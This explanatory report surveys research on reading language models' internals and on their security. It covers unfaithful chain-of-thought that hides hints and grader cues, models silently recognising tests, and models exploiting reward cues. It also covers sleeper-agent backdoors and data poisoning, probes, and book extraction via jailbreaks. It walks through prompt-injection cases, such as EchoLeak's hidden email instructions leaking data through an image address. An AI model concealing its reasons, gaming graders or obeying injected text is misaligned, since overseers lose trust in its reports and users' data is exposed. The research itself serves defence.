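Some evidence also comes from a fully tuned commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They used this method on Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so, which they confirmed by other methods. Researchers can therefore read some of what such a model represents, but they still have to work out separately which part of tuning produced it, or what rule the model follows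 as a result.

A fairer test would put a hidden behaviour into a full tuning run. Olmo 3's tuning data and code are public, so researchers could add examples of the behaviour at one stage, tune a second model without them, and give both to auditors without saying which is which. Tuning the larger version took only about nine days, so a well-funded laboratory could afford several runs with different behaviours. If auditors with access to the activations found behaviours that auditors who could only chat with the models missed, and reported none in the models without them, the methods would have worked on something close to a real assistant. If they did no better than the chat-only auditors, the laboratory results would provide little evidence about commercial models.

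OpenAI could run a harder test without planting anything. Its saved versions of o3 already differ in how strongly they favour the grader, and Højmark and colleagues have measured the difference. Researchers who haven't seen those measurements could try to rank the versions using only the models' activations.

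## Whether a model's own explanations can replace inspection

A company that can't interpret its assistant's activations can still ask the assistant why it gave an answer. The assistant will reply fluently, and many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If these explanations were reliable, most users would have little need to inspect neurons or circuits.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be misleading, even for a simple sum. Claude correctly answered 36 + 59, and when Anthropic's researchers asked how, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1. Circuit tracing instead showed two calculations running in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. If the first calculation puts the sum in the range from 88 to 97, for example, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95,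 so the model doesn't need to carry the 1.

People often explain in writing how to carry digits, so a model can learn that explanation from text. But it has to develop its own internal way of adding, and nothing in ordinary training teaches it to describe that method. Claude could therefore have misdescribed its method without trying to hide it.

### Planting a hint

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the answer. Researchers have no list of a model's real reasons to check against, so they supply a possible reason themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

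Some switches to the hinted option would have happened without the hint. Suppose that on 100 questions with four options each, a model switches to the hinted option 30 times and to one of the two remaining options 10 times. If chance switches are spread evenly across the options, about 5 of the 30 were due to chance and 25 to the hint. If the model mentions the hint in 10 of these cases, its faithfulness rate is 40 percent (10 of 25) rather than 33 percent (10 of 30).

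Anthropic used this method in 2025 to test the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had influenced the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

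Young then tested 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The range is wide partly because the models differ, but the scoring method also affects the rates. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* describes an attempt to repeat Anthropic's DeepSeek-R1 result. A recent judge model rated R1 as far more faithful than Anthropic had reported, while an older judge gave a figure close to Anthropic's.

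One of R1's answers shows why judges disagree. R1 was asked about a mentally competent patient who refuses insulin, and the prompt included leaked grading code that marked option B, seeking a legal guardian, as correct. R1's reasoning repeatedly favoured respecting the refusal but kept returning to the code. R1 then answered B, citing the patient's age and lack of family but not the code. The newer judge classified this as faithful because the reasoning had cited the code before switching to B. The older one classified it as unfaithful because the reasoning had argued against relying on the code.

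The same project tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. All 30 followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. The test was therefore still useful, although Anthropic had reported that its recent models hardly used such hints any more. All 30 were less faithful about correct hints than about wrong ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of that gap arose because a model sometimes solves a problem on a second attempt without needing the hint. Leaving out questions that a model sometimes got right unaided reduced the gap to 19 points.

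These tests put the hint in the user's prompt, but an assistant that searches files can also pick up a cue from them. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views, using the same words in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. They then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the cue.

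Every model recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for Olmo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. This is a practical problem for a company whose assistant reads customer files. If a file slants an answer, staff would look for the cause in the model's reasoning, where it is less likely to appear.

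### When the model needs to write things down

The hint tests are a hard case for written reasoning because a model can pick the hinted letter without writing anything. But Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers to process each token, so if a long calculation takes more successive steps than fit into them, the model has to continue it through the text it writes. That text is then part of the computation, and a reader can see intermediate results in it. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain* notes that many important capabilities still require models to reason in writing.

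The evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning is only a partial guide to how it reaches its answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes probes that detect when a model already has its final answer but goes on writing. How often this happened depended on the task's difficulty, and stopping early saved up to 68 percent of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. In earlier experiments that Young describes, researchers cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task, so results from one kind of question are weak evidence about another.

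An explanation can leave out a cause of the model's answer and still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether a model's explanation of one answer helps a second model predict the first model's answers to related questions. For instance, an explanation of a heart disease diagnosis might help predict the model's diagnosis for a patient with slightly different test results. The explanations helped for every model tested, and they contained information that an outside observer didn't have.

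This reply is weakest for decisions that take little reasoning. A model can flatter a customer or exploit a flawed test without working through many steps, so it may not need to write down its reason. The reply may also weaken over time, since newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Many users can't read a model's full reasoning. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 show it, but the recent Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models in the 30-model test return only a summary. The hints that the GPT-5.6 models followed rarely appeared in their summaries, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they were also missing from the full reasoning. A business that builds on such a model may show its customers only the final answer. In a keyword search of his results, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6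 percent of the final answers.

### Asking a model about an injected concept

Explanations would deserve more trust if models had some access to their own activations. Lindsey (2026) tested for such access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the vector to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

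At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept and named it correctly in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injections also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before writing the word, because otherwise it could have read the concept from its own text. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model reported detecting nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

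Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that models can use this access when nobody asks them to introspect. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected a vector representing "bread" into the model's activations before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intentional. So the model's account of its intention depended on its internal state, but someone able to alter that state could make the account false.

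*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced open models' ability to detect an injected thought to features that respond to the disturbance and suppress other features that would produce the answer "no". The ability seems to come from preference training. The pretrained version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to notice a thought in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not one had been injected. Olmo 3.1 32B still couldn't tell the difference after supervised fine-tuning, and began to do so only after preference training.

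Tuning also suppresses this ability. At one injection strength, the tuned Gemma detected 10.8 percent of injections and raised no false alarms. Removing the direction responsible for refusals raised detection to 63.8 percent and false alarms to 7.3 percent of control trials. The model both detected the injection and correctly named the concept in only 24.1 percent of cases. Even with the higher detection rate, its reports would be of limited use for finding rare problems. If one conversation in 100 contained such a disturbance, only about 8 percent of the model's reports would be true.

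Researchers dispute whether this is introspection at all. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model may only detect that something is odd, wherever the oddity comes from, and tests this by comparing injections with matched manipulations of the prompt. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found some introspection beyond what its controls could explain, but the results depended heavily on the prompt, and detecting an injection was separate from knowing its content. Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model's internal probabilities showed that it had detected an injection, but it usually denied this in its written answers.

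None of these experiments tests whether a model can explain an ordinary decision, such as why it refused a customer's request. They show that self-reports can depend on internal states, but not that they usually do.

### Training a model to describe activations

Researchers can also have a second model explain the first. This second model, called an activation oracle, is typically a tuned copy of the model under study. Researchers insert the first model's activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt and add a question in plain language (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026). One training recipe uses 4,500 steps of 64 examples each (*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, 2026). Three-eighths of the examples are about the user, three-eighths are about the surrounding text, and the remaining quarter are about what the model will write next.

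To train an oracle, someone has to know the right answers, and nobody has right answers about why a model refused a request. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on Claude Opus 4.6, avoids this problem. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, describes an activation h, and the other, the reconstructor, rebuilds it from the description as ĥ. Training reduces the average of |h − ĥ|². The researchers report the result as

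variance explained = 1 − (average error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

Both copies first learn from Claude's summaries of text, which gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises the score to 0.6 to 0.8, so a few paragraphs can preserve most of the variation in thousands of numbers.

The descriptions have led to real discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that, well before it began to answer, the model had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

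Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a description of a model's activations could identify a cause of its behaviour. They gave Opus 4.6 much the same odd-number test as o3, and it usually gave one of the even numbers that the prompt rewarded, without mentioning the reward. They then edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between the two. This made the model much more likely to give an odd number.

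Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that the descriptions also indicated that the model was aware of being tested on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1 percent of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The difference is in the expected direction, but nobody can check the individual cases against what the model "really" believed.

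### How the descriptions go wrong

Natural language autoencoders often invent details. In an example from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a description correctly identified a Korean language event in the text but placed it at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, when it was apparently at Cornell. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model is thinking might be wrong more often or less often.

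Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the more basic objection that a description can be good enough to recover an activation and still explain it wrongly. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "the user is lying" whenever the activation came from a question about tax. The reconstructor could learn to turn that phrase back into the right activation, and the pair would score well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the score. This is good evidence that the descriptions don't rely on a secret code, but the false claim about lying would survive translation too.

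Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became worse at revealing a model's unwritten mathematical reasoning after the early stages of training, even as reconstruction improved. Rewarding accurate claims throughout training made the descriptions vague, but doing so only briefly at the end made them more accurate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) limited the growth of invented claims by training on the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single best guess.

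Activation oracles have similar faults. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that one oracle made up numbers when asked for a model's upcoming answer to an arithmetic problem, and was barely better than chance at predicting whether the model would choose A or B. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the free-text answers from one set of oracles were too generic to check.

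Even so, the descriptions can contain information that the model doesn't give when prompted for it. Bazzani and Mossing prompted Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's native language, age group or historical period. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone, so a more capable model would not have needed the activations.

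### What would settle the question

A good explanation should predict what would have changed the answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a test around this idea. Their software searched for unexpected behaviour in language models and edited the prompts to see what caused it. In one example from the paper version, a model misstated the range of a function. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model made the mistake.

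AI agents then judged claims about such edits. A claim was true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that had read only the transcript. This is the strongest evidence so far against assuming that inspection gives better explanations. The result may also reflect a limit of the activations, which Bazzani and Mossing suspect contain little information about how a model would have answered a different prompt.

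Models can learn to explain themselves better. *Training models to predict and explain* describes training models on the results of these edits. The training also helped the models predict whether a hint had influenced their answers, a task they had not trained on. This result is promising for ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't show what a model would do if it had learned to conceal a reason.

A decisive test would compare three groups of people or agents: one with only the transcript, one that also has the model's explanation, and one that has the transcript and readings of the model's activations. Each group would predict the effects of the same changes to prompts and activations. Some of the models should be trained to conceal a reason for their behaviour. If explanations worked as well as readings even for those models, companies could rely on asking models to explain themselves. If readings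 were better only for those models, asking would be enough for everyday mistakes, but companies would still need inspection to look for deception.

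## Manipulated inputs and poisoned training data

An outsider can also make an assistant misbehave by putting text where the assistant will read it, such as in an email, or by planting text in its training data. Neither attack requires breaking into the company's computers. These attacks are a risk of opacity only to the extent that someone who understood the model could have prevented them.

### One stream of tokens

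In prompt injection, a model follows instructions contained in text that it should only process. If an employer asks an assistant to score job applications, an applicant can hide a request for a high score in a CV, and the assistant may comply. This is indirect injection, because the applicant never talks to the assistant. In direct injection, the user types the conflicting instruction.

The network receives the employer's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens, and the markers that separate them are tokens too. Tuning teaches the model to follow its developer's instructions over anything in a document, but nobody has inspected a large model and shown that this learned behavior holds for every document.

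*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation. David C, the technical director at the agency who wrote the assessment, therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

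The main cause of prompt injection is known. Opacity makes the problem worse because developers can check how well the learned habit works only by attacking the model.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data through indirect injection, without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it in 2025.

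### How often attacks succeed

*FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, tests models as agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor adapts attacks it has found in practice and counts how often they have a serious result, such as data theft.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error (percentage points) |
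|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The newer models from OpenAI and xAI resist attacks much better than those companies' older ones, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce the risk without being able to explain the model. But a newer model isn't always safer. Attacks succeeded 50 percent of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 31.4 percent against the older Kimi K3. An attacker can also keep trying, even against the best model. If each attempt has a 2.4 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 attempts succeeds is better than even. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in the problem and looks for attacks that work,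 so the differences between models are more informative than the exact rates.

OpenAI's own figures show the same weakness. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections and 97.13 percent of indirect ones, so about one in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with one in 35 indirect attacks. The indirect rate matters more for an agent that mostly reads other people's text.

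These rates depend on which attacks the testers tried. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. A firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample.

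Both results can be correct. By the 3/n rule, 720 tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 0.4 percent, but only for attacks like the ones tested. Even that bound is optimistic, because the 720 tests covered only 72 scenarios. Rehberger's attack also never told the model to do anything harmful, so a filter looking for suspicious instructions would have had little to detect.

### Poisoning with a few hundred documents

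Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants text in a model's training data. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers often call a model with a harmful backdoor a sleeper agent.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested many researchers' assumption that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data. That requirement would protect large models, because even 0.1 percent of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

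They measured the effect by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens.

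Souly and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. The tuned model still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

If 250 documents were enough to poison a model the size of Olmo 3, they would make up about one in 14 million of its pretraining tokens, so someone who read a sample of the corpus would almost certainly miss them. But nobody has shown that the number stays constant for models that large. Anthropic notes that the pretraining experiments used simple, low-stakes backdoors. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. The 250-document result is a good reason not to rely on a corpus's size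 for protection, but it isn't evidence that anyone has poisoned a commercial assistant.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can create a backdoor that the poisoned data alone would not. Clarke and colleagues call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. When they added clean examples to their data on cheating, misaligned answers under a special prompt rose from 7 to 16 percent. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate was 4.5 percent, about the same as before tuning, so a tester who didn't know the special prompt would have missed the increase.

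The effect was larger in an experiment with a harmless behaviour. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Another copy of the model, tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added to the tuning data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the tuned copy answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English.

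With only the poisoned lists, the model can't tell whether German goes with number lists or with Michael. It attributes the German mostly to the lists, which make up most of each example, so the effect doesn't show in ordinary conversation. The clean lists rule out that explanation and leave the name. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

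Here L is the share of the hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger is present, p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that is identical except that it lacks the trigger and the behaviour. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

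The formula fits the general pattern but not every result. For example, another small model learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. The language experiments covered only two small models and used tuning data that the researchers built for the purpose.

Even so, the finding undermines the sensible precaution of training a trial model on a contractor's tuning data alone before adding that data to the rest. The trial model could behave well, and a backdoor could still emerge once the developer combined the data.

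### Why testing can't find an unknown trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 3.5 × 10²⁵ sequences of five tokens. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about a trillion years. Random testing gives little reassurance either, because an attacker can deliberately type a phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary use.

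Some backdoors also respond to inputs that resemble the trigger. In the cheating experiment, a prompt similar to the special one produced misaligned answers 9.5 percent of the time, so a tester who tried something close to it might have become suspicious. But in the tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, phrases that looked like the trigger rarely set off the backdoor.

Poisoned training data is a much stronger reason to inspect a model's internals than prompt injection is, because whatever makes the model respond to its trigger is always in the weights, even when the model passes every test.

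### What inspection has found

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers got encouraging early results with a probe for models they had trained to be sleeper agents. They built the probe from the models' activations on a few general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and didn't need to know the trigger. The probe almost perfectly separated prompts on which the models would misbehave from those on which they wouldn't.

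In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch backdoors off using the same kind of direction. In 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. This doesn't refute the 2024 result, because a probe can detect a behaviour along a direction that doesn't control it. But a company can't assume that a direction that detects a backdoor will also disable it.

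Finding the trigger is even harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed they already knew what the backdoor did and looked for what set it off, such as a particular year. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark covering several kinds of attack, reports that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

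A flag is still useful to someone choosing which model to download. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on sleeper agents' tendency to memorise their poisoned training data, which it can sometimes recover. The scanner also looks for unusual attention patterns that appear when the trigger is present. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues) reports that a detector written by an AI agent flagged 91.4 percent of models whose weights the researchers had tampered with, at a false-alarm rate of 9.7 percent. The tampering hardly affected benchmark scores.

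That false-alarm rate is too high for scanning every model on a public website. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the detector would flag about 98 of every 1,000 models, and on average only one of those would have a backdoor. The detector would be much more useful to a company checking a single model that it had other reasons to distrust.

Inspection can also help with the training data. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda report a method that identified the trait hidden in a poisoned dataset without labelled examples of it. They tested it on a collection with both poisoned and clean versions, but a developer with a suspicious dataset may not have both.

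### Probes in production

Reading a model's activations has had its clearest practical success in detecting users who ask for dangerous help. Google and Anthropic both use probes for this, mainly because the model has already computed its activations and a probe adds only a little arithmetic. Using a second language model to check every conversation could double the cost.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple probe gives each token a score and averages the scores:

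score = (1/n) × Σ w·xⱼ, summed over tokens j = 1, …, n

Here w is the direction the probe learned and xⱼ is the list of activations at token j. The average works badly on long prompts. If ten tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.99 and the prompt looks harmless. Taking the highest score would catch the attack, but a single odd token could set off a false alarm. One of Google's best probes takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages.

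The best probes were about as accurate as prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each request, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. A system that combined the two did better than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. It used the probe's result when the score was clearly high or low and passed the remaining 8 percent of prompts to Flash. Google used these findings to put probes into Gemini. But the improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the probes.

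Anthropic first used separate language models as filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these filters added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the assistant and raised the share of ordinary conversations it refused by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that combining probes with such filters made the system cheaper to run and harder to defeat. The researchers compared the systems with each set to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations, or 1,000 in every million.

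The same paper found that the errors of a probe and a filter were more independent of each other than the errors of two filters. This supports Nanda's argument for using several imperfect methods together.

These probes require labelled examples but little understanding of the model. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen without labelled examples also detected harmful text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on such examples. A developer can label thousands of requests for help with a cyberattack but can't label examples of an unknown backdoor, and an injected document may not contain anything that looks harmful.

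### Limiting what the model can do

David C recommends that designers assume someone will eventually fool the model. The most important safeguards are then ordinary software rules that limit what the model can do. For example, when an assistant reads a message from a stranger, it should have no more access than the stranger has. It could summarise the message but couldn't open the company's customer files while doing so. Engineers can check such a rule without understanding how the model works internally. The rule also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet and limits the damage from a backdoor.

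This is a better defence against prompt injection than any inspection method available today. Its main drawback is that it makes assistants less useful. A customer service assistant, for example, has to read messages from strangers and also look up their accounts. The company could limit the assistant's access to the account of the customer who wrote the message, but there is no equally simple solution for a research assistant that combines web pages with confidential documents.

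Human approval involves a similar trade-off. An employee who has to approve every action can stop a bad one, but may stop reading the requests after approving a hundred harmless ones. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which became the default in August 2026, replaces most of these approvals with an automatic check, and Rehberger's attack succeeded against that check.

Limited permissions also can't prevent harm caused by a model's words alone. The assistant that scores CVs can give a dishonest applicant a high score without access to anything else, and a poisoned medical assistant could recommend the wrong dose. An employer could have staff check every recommendation, but would lose much of the time the assistant was supposed to save. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

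## Leaks of training data and private documents

An assistant can leak private information from the material it works with, such as emails and customer files, or from its training data, because a model memorises some of the text it learns from. A company can stop its assistant from reading an email, but nobody can list everything a large model has memorised or reliably remove one piece of it.

### A leak through a workplace assistant

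EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how workplace documents can leak. Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker only had to send an employee an email with hidden instructions. The attacker worded them as if they were for the employee rather than an AI, so that Microsoft's filter for injected instructions would miss them. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents. The instructions told Copilot to put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information to the attacker.

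Microsoft said that the flaw had not affected any customers. Fixing it didn't require understanding the model's neurons, because the attack needed software that mixed a stranger's email with confidential files and loaded images automatically, and engineers can change both behaviors.

Reading activations can help with the related problem of finding personal data before an assistant passes it on. In 2025, Goodfire and the Japanese internet company Rakuten described probes that detect names, addresses and similar details in messages to Rakuten's assistant. Privacy rules kept them from training the probes on customers' real messages, so they used invented ones. The probes still worked on real messages, and did much better than using a model of the same size to search the text for personal data. Goodfire sells this kind of work, so an independent test would be welcome. The probes detect personal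 data in text the model is processing, but can't show what it memorised in training.

### When a text counts as memorised

Researchers call a text extractable if someone can find a prompt that makes the model produce it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues point out in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that this is too broad a test of memorisation. A model told to repeat "cat" a thousand times will produce a long text that it never memorised, and a model that can add will produce sums it has never seen.

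The standard test therefore uses passages that are hard to guess. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers take 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Even if the model had an 80 percent chance of guessing each token from its general knowledge of language, it would get all 50 right only about once in 70,000 attempts.

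In 2022, Carlini and colleagues found that larger models memorise more of their training text, and that a passage is easier to extract the more often it appears in that text. Each tenfold increase in model size or in the number of copies added a roughly constant amount to the share of text they could extract. A famous novel quoted on thousands of websites is therefore at much greater risk of extraction than a letter posted once.

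Morris and colleagues trained small models on text without duplicates. As the training set grew, the models became worse at completing passages from it. Eventually they did no better than on passages outside it, so the completions they still got right were good guesses.

### How much a model can store

To measure how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. The amount memorised, in bits, is

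M = N × S × log₂V − Σ (−log₂P(x)), summed over the N sequences

Here S is the length of each sequence (64 tokens), V is the size of the vocabulary (2,048 tokens), and P(x) is the probability the trained model assigns to sequence x. Each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that had learned nothing would score zero, and one that had memorized every sequence perfectly would score 704 for each.

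M rose as the researchers added sequences, then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, M levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough to store some 36,000 sequences. The limit was around 3.6 bits per parameter across the models they tested.

At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is too little to store most of Llama 3's training data. The 15 trillion training tokens, at about four characters each, would take up about 59 terabytes as plain text, 16,000 times the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues put the corpus at only about 7 terabytes, but that is still nearly 2,000 times what the model could hold.

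The exact capacity is uncertain. Morris and colleagues measured it on models with at most 20 million parameters, and estimates from other tasks differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 for random labels. The conclusion about the corpus as a whole is the same with any of these figures.

They are much less informative about any particular text. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens and a good model can compress it to 3 bits per token. The novel then takes up 300,000 bits, so 3.6 gigabytes would hold 96,000 such novels if the model stored nothing else.

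Finding out which texts a model has stored is also hard. One method looks for passages that the model predicts unusually well. Morris and colleagues calculate that this method does no better than guessing on an average passage once a model has trained on more than about 100 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3.1 8B trained on nearly 1,900. A developer could run the 50-token test on the entire corpus, at great expense, but would find only the passages that the model reproduces when prompted this way. Outsiders usually can't run the test on the entire corpus because they don't have it.

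### What researchers have extracted

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data from ChatGPT by spending about $200 on queries. Some passages contained people's contact details. This was the first large extraction from a commercial chatbot that its maker had tuned not to reproduce its training data.

Two years later, Cooper and colleagues studied how much open-weight models had memorised of books. They found that most models had not memorised most books, but that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel. The model could reproduce nearly all of that novel when given only a short piece of the text.

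Ahmed and colleagues then tried the same with commercial assistants, in August and September 2025. They gave each assistant the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. These are their best results for the first Harry Potter novel, counting only long passages that were nearly verbatim:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
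| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a ranking. Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. Most experiments on eleven books still in copyright recovered no more than 10 percent of the text, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced two of the eleven almost in full. Newer models may behave differently. The study shows that a widely used assistant can contain a whole book, but not how often one would reveal a private person's address.

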